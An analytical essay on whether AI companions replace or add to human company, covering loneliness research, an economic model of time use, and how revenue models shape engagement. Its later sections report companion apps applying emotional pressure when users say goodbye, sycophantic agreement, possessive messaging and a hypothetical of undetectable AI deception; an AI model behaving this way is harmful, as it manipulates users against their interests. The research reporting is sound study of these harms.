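People with few social ties seem more inclined to use AI for companionship, at least among those who already use chatbots. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also gave the researchers their chats. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), an essay on the same evidence, reports that users with smaller social networks were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the service. Since everyone in the sample already used Character.AI, the result does not show whether isolated people are more likely to sign up.

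Users of Replika, an older companion app, look lonelier still. A team led by Bethanie Maples surveyed 1,006 students who had used it for at least a month, and 90% reported loneliness, far more than in comparable groups of students, as SmarterArticles recounts. Thirty of them said, without being prompted, that Replika had stopped them thinking about suicide. Because the survey left out anyone who quit within the first month, it doesn't show whether lonely students were more likely to try Replika or more likely to keep using it. Either would increase the time lonely people spend with AI, but a company or government that wanted to change that would need to know which was happening.

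In the research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier. The Economist's *A new industry of AI companions is emerging* points out that loneliness might lead people to use ChatGPT more, or heavy use might make them lonely. Cathy Fang, one of the researchers, told AI Frontiers that further work would need to examine which causes which. She would also like to recruit people who are already severely lonely. The study excluded anyone under 18, though teenagers are the group most likely to use AI companions.

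However, the idea that isolated people take refuge in AI companions came mainly from research on Replika and Character.AI, whose users had sought out a companion. In the British survey described earlier, most people who had turned to AI for company or support had used a general-purpose assistant, and many of them probably had it open for something else. For example, a student who asks ChatGPT to check an essay might then mention that she is dreading the exam, even if she has plenty of friends and wasn't looking for another.

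Loneliness could explain a large part of AI's share of social time even if most users have good friendships, because lonely users may talk to it for longer. If lonely people make up a fifth of those who use AI for company and talk to it four times as long as the rest, they account for half of the total time.

### Selection and effect

A survey taken once can't distinguish selection, where lonely people choose AI companions, from an effect, where AI companions make people lonelier. Diyi Yang, whose group at Stanford did the Character.AI study, told Stanford HAI that many people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That may well be true, but the same correlation would appear if people went to Character.AI because they were already lonely.

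Testing whether loneliness leads people to AI or AI use makes them lonelier requires measuring people before their use changes, or changing their use at random. A year-long study of adults in Western countries found that loneliness and the use of AI for company each predicted the other, and Zhao and colleagues found that people assigned to give up AI for two weeks became less lonely and socialised more. So lonely people's greater tendency to use AI is unlikely to explain the whole link. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026), a review of research on AI companions, concludes that dependency and the displacement of human contact have been documented in some users, but that stronger evidence from long-term studies is needed before extending this to whole populations.

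People who were already isolated can have a high AI share even if AI has no effect on their social lives. Suppose two neighbours each spend 45 minutes a day with an AI companion, and one has 15 minutes of human company a day while the other has 105. Their AI shares are 75% and 30%, though neither has stopped seeing anyone. A survey that found high AI shares among isolated people would therefore not show that AI had isolated them.

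### Could companions deepen social inequality?

In September 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* published *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*, by Zhang Qiyang of Singapore Management University, Zhang Renwen of Nanyang Technological University and Liu Nan of Duke-NUS Medical School. They think that whether AI companions are good or bad for a person depends on how much human support that person already has, so it is a mistake to ask the question about people in general.

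According to researchers whose argument SmarterArticles summarises, people with strong families and friendships tend to use companions to supplement those relationships, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation or to calm down at night when a friend is asleep. People who are lonely, isolated or unable to get mental health care are more likely to use a companion in place of human contact. Over time they practise less with people and lose some of their social skills, which makes human company harder to find. The researchers call this loss of skills social deskilling. They describe the overall pattern as the rich getting richer, because people with strong relationships benefit while isolated people fall further behind.

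The paper uses a model from safety science to explain why some users come to harm. In this model, an accident happens when gaps in several layers of protection line up. A lonely teenager might have parents who don't notice, no counsellor at school, and an app with no procedure for a crisis, when any one of these protections could have been enough if it had worked. The researchers consider regulation the most urgent gap, since most countries treat AI companions as ordinary consumer apps.

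Older research on the internet supports part of this. In 1998 a team led by the psychologist Robert Kraut reported that people who had recently gone online became slightly lonelier and more depressed. Those effects had largely faded when the team followed the same households for longer. In a second, larger sample, published in 2002, internet use was associated with better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. The parallel with AI companions is close, but lonely people on the internet of the 1990s were mostly talking to other people. AI companions could be worse for isolated users because they don't lead to contact with other people, or better because they are more reliably kind than strangers in a chat room.

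The Singapore paper is a framework built from existing studies, with no new experiment. There is reasonable evidence that people with smaller networks use AI more for companionship, but much weaker evidence that this reduces their social skills. The argument depends on the second claim, because if companions only gave isolated people something to do in the evening, inequality in human company would stay as it was.

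Another serious objection is that people with the least human company have the fewest hours of it to lose to an AI companion. A widow who sees only her daughter, on Sundays, can spend every weekday evening with a chatbot without missing a conversation with a person. The chatbot would reduce her time with people only if it stopped her from doing something she would otherwise have done, such as joining a choir. That is more likely for a lonely student surrounded by people his own age than for someone who can't easily leave the house.

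If they are right, poorer people will probably be the most affected. *Global Trends and Disparities in Social Isolation* notes that most evidence shows a higher risk of isolation among disadvantaged groups, who face more discrimination, often live apart from better-off people, and have friends and relatives with less help to give. Some research suggests that people on low incomes make up for hardship with strong networks. But a cheap or free AI companion is most attractive to someone who can't afford a therapist or an evening out.

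AI's share of all social time could stay low even if isolated people came to rely on AI heavily. Suppose one adult in ten spends 15 minutes a day with people and an hour with an AI companion, while everyone else spends 65 minutes with people and two minutes with AI. AI then makes up 80% of the isolated group's social time and 3% of everyone else's. Isolated people account for about three quarters of the time spent with AI for company, but AI still makes up less than 12% of all social time.

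## Would better AI companions replace human company or add to it?

Better AI companions could reduce or increase the time people spend with other people, depending mainly on how readily they accept AI in place of human company. Isolated people are too few to raise AI's share of all social time much on their own, so a high share would require people who already have friends and partners to spend much of their time with AI instead.

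### The case for replacement

Besides being available at any hour without travel, an AI companion turns nobody down, and the user has no duty to listen in return.

For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults, most of whom also shared key moments from their chat histories. One woman, whose friends were busy and lived in other cities, said her AI partner spared her the anxiety of waiting for a reply. An 18-year-old man said that real people require small talk and physical effort, while AI is instant, and that he hardly ever asked his companion how she felt. A student who used Character.AI said that after a conversation she felt she had got her "socialization for the day" without bothering anyone.

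Her remark is the study's clearest evidence of replacement, because the chatbot had met a need she might otherwise have taken to a friend. Another woman went from chatting for two hours a day to chatting from the time she woke up until she fell asleep. A third stopped joining calls with her friends, but she also gave up video games, so only part of her time with the companion replaced time with people.

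Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from online groups that discuss companion apps, so their participants were people for whom an AI partner had already worked. Several had turned to AI during a bad period and needed it less afterwards. One woman started after a breakup with a human partner and deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. But of the seven participants who broke up with their AI partners, five went back.

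AI company could also replace some human company by becoming more enjoyable. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, makes a general version of this argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He builds on the economist Gary Becker's 1965 point that many pleasures mainly use up time rather than money. Most people wouldn't sit through a dull film even if it were free. As machines provide better experiences, spending an hour with a person means giving up something better, even if the person is as good company as ever. Trammell cites a 2026 paper by Yanagimoto which suggests that people have fewer children partly because raising a child is about as much fun as it always was, while the alternatives keep improving.

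### Ngo's case for complements

An interviewer on Hsu's podcast asked Ngo whether humans will all end up disconnected because they can't compete with perfect AI partners. Ngo replied that a person could have several AI partners and a human one, and that ideally the AI partners would help their user find human partners. He also expected human company to gain status as it became scarcer, and thought people might trust AI less as it became more intelligent. He added that things could go either way.

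AI might help people find and keep human company. Some people already use chatbots to flirt with their matches on the dating app Hinge, according to *Humanity as a Service*, a blog post about AI and robot companions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that companions could help people work through relationship problems, and could be especially useful to those whose disabilities make it hard to take part in social life. Some of Chen and Hiniker's participants became better at communicating and clearer about what they wanted from a partner, and some felt more confident about waiting for someone who would treat them well. But others came to expect more than a human partner could give, or lost interest in finding one.

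Having an AI partner and a human one at the same time is fairly common among young Americans. Chen and Hiniker cite a survey of 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. This shows that the two can coexist, but not that the AI helps the human relationship. A couple can stay together even if one of them spends every evening talking to a chatbot. If an AI companion did help people build human relationships, they would need it less, so whether companies build one depends on how they make money.

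Some experiments suggest that people value a thing more when others can't have it, especially if a human made it. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, describes several that he ran with colleagues. In one, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others couldn't get it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. In another, people bid on art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist and 21% to the value of one made with AI. Imas later said on Patel's podcast that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, so the exact gap is uncertain.

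Human partners already have more status than AI ones. Chen and Hiniker's participants often felt ashamed of their relationships with AI, and one man said the worst part was that he couldn't tell anyone. This stigma would probably weaken if AI partners became common, which is when it would matter most for the share of social time people spend with AI.

A bigger problem is that the status argument depends on human company being scarce. If nearly everyone has a human partner, having one brings little status. Ngo's argument explains why people might still prize human company when AI companions take up 80% of social time, but it gives little reason to expect that share to stay at 5%. As Trammell points out, the rich can also compete for status in other ways, such as buying sports teams or founding rocket companies.

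Even without scarcity, status can keep people together if it comes from belonging to a group. Clara Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes societies where people's standing came from their relationships rather than their work. Her examples include the court of Louis XIV at Versailles, rich women in a Midwestern city in the 1980s, and working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End in the 1950s. The West Enders met relatives and childhood friends in each other's apartments after work and talked late into the night. If AI takes over most work and similar groups form again, their members might hardly use AI for company.

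But these groups were hard to join and strict with their members. One of the rich women still called herself an outsider twenty years after marrying into one of the city's oldest families. In the West End, boys could be bullied for doing too well at school. People who didn't fit in would have good reason to turn to AI, so in a society like this, insiders might spend little of their social time with AI while everyone else spends a very large share of theirs.

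*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that people often find AI companions accepting and come to trust them deeply. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a young man in rural Brazil, had told a girlfriend something private and it spread through his circle of friends. He felt safer telling ChatGPT because the company had no interest in gossip about him. Ngo was talking about a different kind of trust, which is trust in the AI's motives. An AI much more intelligent than its user could be deceiving them, and they would have no way to know.

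Another participant did worry about motives. She wondered whether her AI partner liked her or was only programmed to act as if he did, and whether he was still the same after each update. She stopped talking to him, missed him, and returned within days. So people who distrust a companion may still not leave it. They may also never come to distrust it, because an AI that could deceive people undetected could presumably also make itself seem trustworthy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* analysed 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models are becoming more inclined to form relationships with users. Ngo's argument is a good reason to be careful with very intelligent companions, but it is weak evidence that people will avoid them.

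### A model of the choice

A simple model makes it easier to see where the two sides disagree. Suppose someone has T hours for their social life. They spend H hours with people and A hours with AI. Each hour with people takes another c hours to arrange, which includes travelling, messaging and waiting, while AI takes no arranging. Then

(1 + c)H + A = T

Let q be the quality of AI company, so that A hours with AI provide an amount qA. Let w be the weight the person gives to AI company relative to human company. Finally, σ (sigma) measures how easily one replaces the other. A standard way for economists to describe the benefit of two things that partly replace each other is

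U = [H^r + w(qA)^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The best split of time follows in a few steps:

1. At the best split, an extra hour of the person's time must bring the same benefit whichever way they spend it. Otherwise they could do better by moving time from one to the other.
2. An extra hour with people adds benefit in proportion to H^(r−1), but uses up 1 + c hours. The benefit per hour used is H^(r−1)/(1 + c).
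3. An extra hour with AI uses up one hour and, on the same scale, adds wq^r × A^(r−1).
4. Setting these equal and rearranging gives (A/H)^(1−r) = (1 + c)w × q^r.
5. Since 1 − r = 1/σ, raising both sides to the power σ gives the result:

A/H = [(1 + c)w]^σ × q^(σ−1)

The AI share is this ratio divided by one plus the ratio. The share doesn't depend on T, so it is the same whether the person has two or five hours for their social life.

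The effect of better AI depends on whether σ is above or below 1, because the exponent on q is σ − 1. The table assumes that an hour with people takes an hour to arrange (c = 1) and that the weight on AI, w, is 1/4.

| Quality of AI company (q) | AI share if σ = 0.5 | AI share if σ = 1 | AI share if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 26% | 33% | 67% |

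These numbers only illustrate how the model works. They are not estimates, and nobody knows the right value of σ.

When σ is 3, the person mainly wants someone to talk to and doesn't much mind whether it is a human. As AI quality rises from 1 to 4, the share of their social time spent with AI rises from 11% to 67%. If they have three hours in total, including time spent arranging to see people, their time with people falls from 85 minutes to 45.

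When σ is 0.5, the person wants a certain amount of both kinds of company. They might talk to an AI to calm down after work before going out with friends. If a better AI calms them down in ten minutes instead of thirty, they can leave earlier. The AI's share of their social time falls from 41% to 26%, and their time with people rises from 66 minutes to 76.

Ngo's view that humans and AI are complements fits a low σ, while economists who expect machines to replace human services tend to assume a very high one. Trammell illustrates his point about time with a formula in which every hour with people is worth the same amount. Once an hour of machine-made experience is worth more than that, the best choice is to spend no time with people, because the formula treats the two kinds of hours as interchangeable. Someone who gets tired of one kind of company, or wants different things from each, would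 keep some of both.

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, makes a similar assumption. Restrepo asks the reader to imagine an AI that perfectly emulates the world's best therapists, knows the patient completely and never gets tired. He doubts that anyone would still insist on a human. In his model, human and computer work add together, so enough computing power can make up for any lack of human touch. That seems plausible for treating anxiety, where the patient mostly cares about getting better. It is much less plausible for friendship, where people may care partly that a particular person chose to spend time with them.

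So σ probably differs between kinds of company. It may be high for complaining about work at midnight and low for celebrating a birthday. An experiment could help measure it by randomly giving people better or worse companions and recording how much time they spend with friends. Taking AI away altogether is less informative, because it frees up time whatever the value of σ. The extra socialising that Zhao and colleagues observed when people gave up AI is therefore compatible with either a high or a low σ.

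When σ is high, AI can also increase human company by making people easier to meet. Suppose an assistant finds the one evening when four friends are free and books the table, which cuts c from 1 to 0.5. With σ = 3 and q = 2, the AI share drops from 33% to 17%. This may be the most promising version of Ngo's wingman, because it works even for people who would happily talk to either an AI or a person.

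### When other people withdraw

How hard it is to arrange human company depends partly on how other people spend their time. If a man's friends spend their evenings with AI companions, he has to contact more of them before finding one who is free. A choir that loses half its singers may close, and the remaining singers then have to travel further to find another.

Earlier technology for keeping in touch, such as the phone, gave company to the people at both ends, whereas an AI companion gives it only to the user, whose friends then have one fewer person to talk to. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that AI companions can take up people's social attention without another human taking part, and suggest that a widespread shift towards them could weaken the relationships on which communities depend.

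The next table shows how much the cost of arranging company matters, with w still at a quarter.

| Extra hours to arrange an hour with people (c) | σ = 3, q = 2 | σ = 3, q = 4 | σ = 0.5, q = 2 | σ = 0.5, q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 26% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% | 41% | 33% |

If AI replaces people easily, raising c from 1 to 3 increases the AI share from 33% to 80% even if AI doesn't improve. If AI also improves, the share reaches 94%, close to Ngo's highest figure. The first row roughly describes people who live together and get on well, since they can talk without arranging anything. Their AI share stays fairly low even with good AI, so the number of people living alone could matter a lot.

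This feedback can produce two stable outcomes for the same people with the same AI. Take σ = 3 and q = 2, and suppose that c is 1 while the average AI share is below 50%. Above 50%, clubs and cafés close because too few people go out, and c rises to 3. If everyone starts at 33%, company is easy to arrange and 33% remains each person's best choice. If everyone starts at 80%, company is hard to arrange and 80% remains the best choice. A starting share of 45% would fall to 33%, and one of 55% would rise to 80%.

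The rise in the share could also be hard to reverse. Suppose AI quality, q, doubles from 2 to 4 for a few years. The share rises to 67%, then clubs close, which raises c to 3 and the share to 94%. If q then returns to 2, the share falls only to 80%, because the clubs are still closed. Worse AI alone would bring the share below 50% only if q fell below 1, half its original level.

A single sharp threshold is a simplification, though a gradual rise in c can have the same effect if it is steep enough. The result also depends on σ. If σ is 0.5 and q is 2, the AI share is only 41% even when c is 3. That is below the threshold, so clubs would reopen and the share would return to 33%.

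Other forces could work against the feedback. If human company gained status as it became scarce, people would put less weight, w, on AI. Cutting w from a quarter to an eighth would cancel a rise in c from 1 to 3 and keep AI's share of social time at 33%. Automation might also counter the feedback, since people without jobs could more easily be free at the same time. The West Enders, who lived near each other and had little ambition at work, saw their friends almost constantly.

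#### Skill and habit

Social deskilling would have much the same effect as a higher c, but on one person at a time. If conversation becomes tiring for someone out of practice, the weight on AI relative to people, w, rises. If w doubles from a quarter to a half, the AI share goes from 33% to 80% with σ = 3 and q = 2, just as it does when c rises from 1 to 3. More time with AI could then leave the person with less practice, which would raise the share further. Habit could have a similar effect without any loss of skill, if someone opens the app every evening before thinking of calling anyone.

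Reopening a club would do less for people who have lost social skills, because they might no longer want to go. Lost skills could therefore be a longer-lasting problem than a shortage of places to meet.

The evidence that people lose their social skills is still weak. Zhang and colleagues raise only the possibility that, after long experience with AI, people might start to find the give and take of human relationships hard work.

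### Touch, shared activity and children

Many of the faults people find in AI companions are software problems. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants used to confide in his companion after arguments with his mother, but stopped because it kept losing track of earlier conversations. Another told her companion she was going to bed because she was angry with it, and it wished her goodnight. Better memory and a better grasp of mood would fix these problems, which would raise q in the model.

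However, better conversation can't replace physical presence. A woman who used Replika ended her AI relationship partly because she wanted to spend time physically together. She could tell her companion about a film, but it could discuss the film only by looking things up, and they couldn't watch it together. Video might partly solve that problem, but it would help less with what another participant wanted, which was for her AI partner to be with her when she saw beautiful scenery on her travels.

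AI companions can't hug anyone, share a meal or have children. One participant told her AI partner that she was pregnant, and they acted out check-ups and shopping for baby clothes. The role-play may have been satisfying, but it can't replace raising a child for someone who wants to. Children also provide daily company at home that nobody has to arrange. If people have fewer children because other ways of spending time have improved, as Yanagimoto suggests, they will have fewer relatives to see later.

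These needs limit the AI share for as long as people keep spending time on them. Suppose someone has three hours of social time a day, and one of those hours goes to activities that need another body, such as cuddling, dancing or playing football. If AI took over two thirds of the other two hours, its share would be 44%. If it took over both hours, its share would be 67%. To reach 95%, the person would have to cut the physical hour to nine minutes or have a machine that could do those activities with them.

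Robots could eventually be that machine. In late 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng showed a humanoid robot called IRON, which walked so much like a person that the company had to prove no one was inside. *Humanity as a Service* predicts that consumer humanoids will cost between $20,000 and $50,000 over the next five years or so. It argues that companionship is easier for robots than most physical work, because robots usually fail when they have to touch objects, and a companion hardly needs to touch anything.

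This argument is good for robots that talk and keep someone company in a room, but poor for robots that provide touch, because touch is the contact that causes trouble. Robots have become better at handling objects, but in late 2026 they are still far from safely holding a frail person or looking after a toddler. For now, a robot body gives a chatbot more presence than physical affection. Simple robots can still be good company, and some older people already have Paro, a robot seal.

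If robots become able to provide touch, AI companions will be able to replace more human company. People who mostly want physical comfort may accept it from a machine, but those who want to be desired by another person may not accept a robot, however good it is.

### Will people keep paying for humans?

Imas and Trammell disagree about a related economic question, whether people will keep wanting services from humans once machines can do everything equally well. Imas thinks they will. He expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a human's involvement. This sector includes teachers, nurses, therapists, hospitality workers and artists.

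Imas's main evidence is that people buy different things as they get richer. When machines made farming more productive, food became cheap and Americans spent their extra income on other things. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was wider for categories such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If AI makes most goods cheap, Imas expects more people to spend as the rich do now.

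Trammell agrees that demand for humans could last, but thinks new inventions will probably outweigh it. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly all their money on singers. People did get far richer, but they spent the money on cars, smartphones and other things the Mongolians couldn't have imagined. He also notes that Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today, because companies kept inventing alternatives.

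Imas replies that he and Trammell are partly answering different questions. Trammell asks whether workers will keep a large share of total income in the long run. Imas accepts that this share may fall, but he argues that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy. He also thinks the decline of craftsmen proves little, because most people in the past were too poor to pay extra for a handmade chair when factories made cheap ones.

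In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell answers that today's rich are a poor guide to the future. Studying a medieval Englishman with forty times the average income wouldn't have shown how an American on $40,000 spends money now, because so many new products have appeared since. I think this is the stronger point about the long run, but Imas can fairly reply that his category is broad. It includes not just singers, who take up a tiny share of spending, but also education, care and hospitality, which employ tens of millions of Americans.

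On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Imas and Patel discussed whether people will keep preferring humans. Imas said people might get used to AI therapists and come to see them as better. But he also argued that evolution should spread the preference for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel pointed out that this depends on how people reproduce in future. Even if Imas is right, natural selection works over many generations, so it can't do much to stop a shift towards AI within a few decades.

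Both economists mainly discuss money, but people can pay humans and still spend their time with AI. A woman could spend a large part of her income on a weekly hour with a human therapist and talk to a free chatbot every night. Trammell's argument about the value of time bears more directly on friendship, because friends don't charge for their company. Imas's strongest evidence is about what people will pay for a print or a product, and he says economists lack good data on how much people value having a human involved. He would like researchers to offer people the same service with and without a human in each part, and measure how much more they would pay to keep the human.

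## How do companies' products and revenue affect the time people spend?

Companies profit from longer conversations when an extra hour of chat brings in more money than it costs to run. This probably isn't the case yet for many free users, but running costs are falling so fast that it could be within a year.

### Subscriptions, advertising and paid extras

Advertising gives a company the most direct reason to keep people talking, because every extra hour lets it show more ads. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether she talks for ten minutes a day or four hours. A company that sells extras earns money from whatever leads to a purchase, which may be a long attachment or a brief temptation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives the example of a companion that responds to a goodbye by offering to show the user a selfie. A company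 that charged for pictures could earn money from that message in seconds.

Subscriptions might protect users from this. The seller pays for the computing behind every message, so it earns most from subscribers who seldom use the product. It also needs people to renew, and those who feel manipulated may cancel and warn their friends.

But people also cancel subscriptions they hardly use. Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month, people who renew stay for another six months, and an hour of chat costs the company one cent. An extra hour then pays for itself if it raises the chance of renewal by more than one in 6,000. For someone who is certain to renew, an extra hour only adds cost. A subscription company therefore has a strong reason to turn casual users into regular ones, but little reason to get someone who already chats for two hours a day to chat for four.

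One cent an hour is a realistic computing cost for text chat. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, said in a sworn declaration that the service had about 12 million monthly users and that active users averaged about 120 minutes a day, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). If all 12 million talked that long every day, they would use 720 million hours a month. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, or $7 million a month, according to *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (PYMNTS, 2026). That is about one cent an hour, or four cents if only a quarter of the monthly users were active on a given day.

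At those costs, a subscriber who talks for two hours a day uses between 60 cents and $2.40 of computing a month, which a $10 fee easily covers. The cost of messages therefore limits a company mainly when it serves people who don't pay. Character.AI earned about $2.5 million from advertising in August 2026, or 36 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in an average month. Some of that computing served subscribers, so the company probably earned more than 36 cents per dollar of computing for free users, but it may still have lost money on each extra hour they spent talking.

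The lower of the two earlier estimates for adults assumed that regular Character.AI users spent an hour a day on it. Using 120 minutes instead raises the average adult's AI share from just under 1% to about 1.5%. But as Rijo points out, the declaration doesn't make clear whether the 120-minute average was measured before or after the company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s.

### What happens as AI gets cheaper

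Epoch AI's estimate of AI prices suggests that the cost of serving free users won't hold companies back for long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the price of answering a PhD-level science question at a fixed level of accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

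If Character.AI's computing costs fell at that rate, its August 2026 advertising revenue would cover them after about five months. Prices fall more slowly for abilities that AI has had for a while. Roodman and Bye estimate that two years after a model first reaches a given score, the price of that performance is falling 4.7-fold a year. Even at that slower rate, advertising would cover the computing costs after about eight months.

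These benchmarks don't test conversation, and Roodman and Bye warn against treating their numbers as exact. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on the article, points out that AI companies have been using investors' money to sell at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy.

Companies may also spend the savings on better models, voice or longer memory. The cost of an hour with a companion would then fall less, but the companion would be better company. In the model from the last section, better company raises the AI share of anyone who readily accepts AI in place of people.

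### Features that lengthen use

Companions can hold people's attention without anyone planning it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* traces several features to a mix of causes, including training that rewards engagement, pressure to make money, and fiction about jealous lovers in the training data. The paper presents nearly all of these links as hypotheses for others to test.

A companion that remembers past conversations is better to talk to, because the user doesn't have to explain again who her sister is. Memory also makes leaving harder, because there is no standard way to move a companion from one service to another. Someone who switches to a better product may lose years of shared history.

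**Agreement with the user** is common even in products not sold as companions. One evaluation cited in the paper found flattering or overly agreeable behaviour in about 58% of interactions. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was too agreeable, and found that it had also validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. Models behave this way partly because people rate agreeable answers highly and developers train models on those ratings. But a person can rate an answer highly and then close the app, so high ratings don't prove that agreement makes people use a product for longer.

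**Voice** could add hours of use when people can't type, such as while driving or cooking. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted human-like assistants more and told them more about themselves. If people mostly talk to a companion while doing chores alone, voice could raise AI's share of social time without reducing time with anyone else.

**When the AI messages first**, the user no longer has to think of opening the app. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes a hypothetical companion that sends anxious messages when its user is offline or with friends. A complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Replika of doing something similar by flooding new users with declarations of love and need.

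**Romantic roleplay** creates an expectation of frequent contact and, for some people, of exclusivity. One Replika user reported that his companion had told him several times that it would prefer he not date anyone else. Some people deliberately choose a jealous companion, since Character.AI offered a character called "possessive boyfriend". A company that removed every such character would override what those users want.

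**Relationships with AI companions have no natural end**, so the user has to end them. Human friendships often fade when someone moves away or has a child, but a companion stays available for as long as the company runs it. Some Replika users have felt guilty about deleting their companion or leaving it idle. In the 1990s, some Tamagotchi, the pocket-sized digital pets, had a gentler ending in which they grew up, found a partner and left. Companies have little reason to copy this design if they lose revenue when a relationship ends.

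Most companions are also built for one person at a time. The paper compares this with YouTube, which can't recommend videos for a group and so encourages people to watch alone. A companion that could follow a conversation among four friends might take away less of their time together.

Few of these mechanisms have direct experimental support. In a 2018 experiment, researchers asked people to switch off a robot that, at random, either objected fearfully or stayed silent. More people left the robot on when it objected, and many of them mentioned compassion as a reason. This supports the idea that people feel protective of machines, but the experiment didn't measure how long anyone would keep using one. Companies could easily test the effect of memory or unprompted messages by switching these features off for randomly chosen users and recording how many minutes those users spend, but they have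 little reason to publish the results.

### Emotional pressure at goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested one way of keeping people in a conversation. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. Farewells were more common in long conversations.

The researchers then audited six of the most downloaded companion apps. GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

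| App | How it described itself | Ads at the time | Replies with emotional pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | "Free, Private, and Unrestricted" character chats | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | "Create Your AI-Powered Universe" | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | "The AI companion who cares" | No | 31% |
| Character.AI | Millions of user-created characters and voices | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | "Social AI platform" | Yes | 13.5% |
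| Flourish | "24/7 Wellness Buddy" | No | 0% |

The five apps other than Flourish averaged 37.4%. Flourish was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras, and it is a public benefit corporation, so its legal purpose includes a public good as well as profit. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave when they want to.

The link with advertising is weaker. The three apps with ads averaged 43%, compared with 29% for Replika and Character.AI, but one of those three, Chai, had the lowest rate of all five apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some of the clinging may have come from the characters' personalities rather than from a company's plan to keep users online.

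To measure the effect on use, the team had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read similar exchanges from an invented company's app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it.

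| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

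Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send more messages without staying much longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. About three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

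These results weaken the argument that the need for trust will keep subscription companies from manipulating users. Pleading and grabbing made people want to quit, so a company that cares about renewals should avoid them. But the hint kept people longest without making them any more likely to want to quit, so the risk of losing subscribers would not deter a company from using it.

However, manipulative replies to goodbyes add very little to the time people spend with companions. Each adds about 40 seconds on average, weighting each tactic's effect by how common it was in the audit. Only 37.4% of goodbyes got such a reply, and fewer than a quarter of conversations contained a goodbye, so the average gain is under four seconds per conversation. The gain could be larger if people came back sooner the next day, which the experiments didn't measure. To raise AI's share of social time much, companies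 would need features that bring people back every day, and there is far less evidence about those.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Two years later, investors valued it at $1 billion (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Families then sued the company, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. One of the teenagers was Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the company's characters. The company settled several of these lawsuits in early 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

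In October 2025 Character.AI began to stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats, giving up some of its most eager customers. Lawsuits and regulators can therefore make a company reduce use that its revenue depends on. At about the same time, the company was building an advertising business that earned more the more time adults spent on its service.

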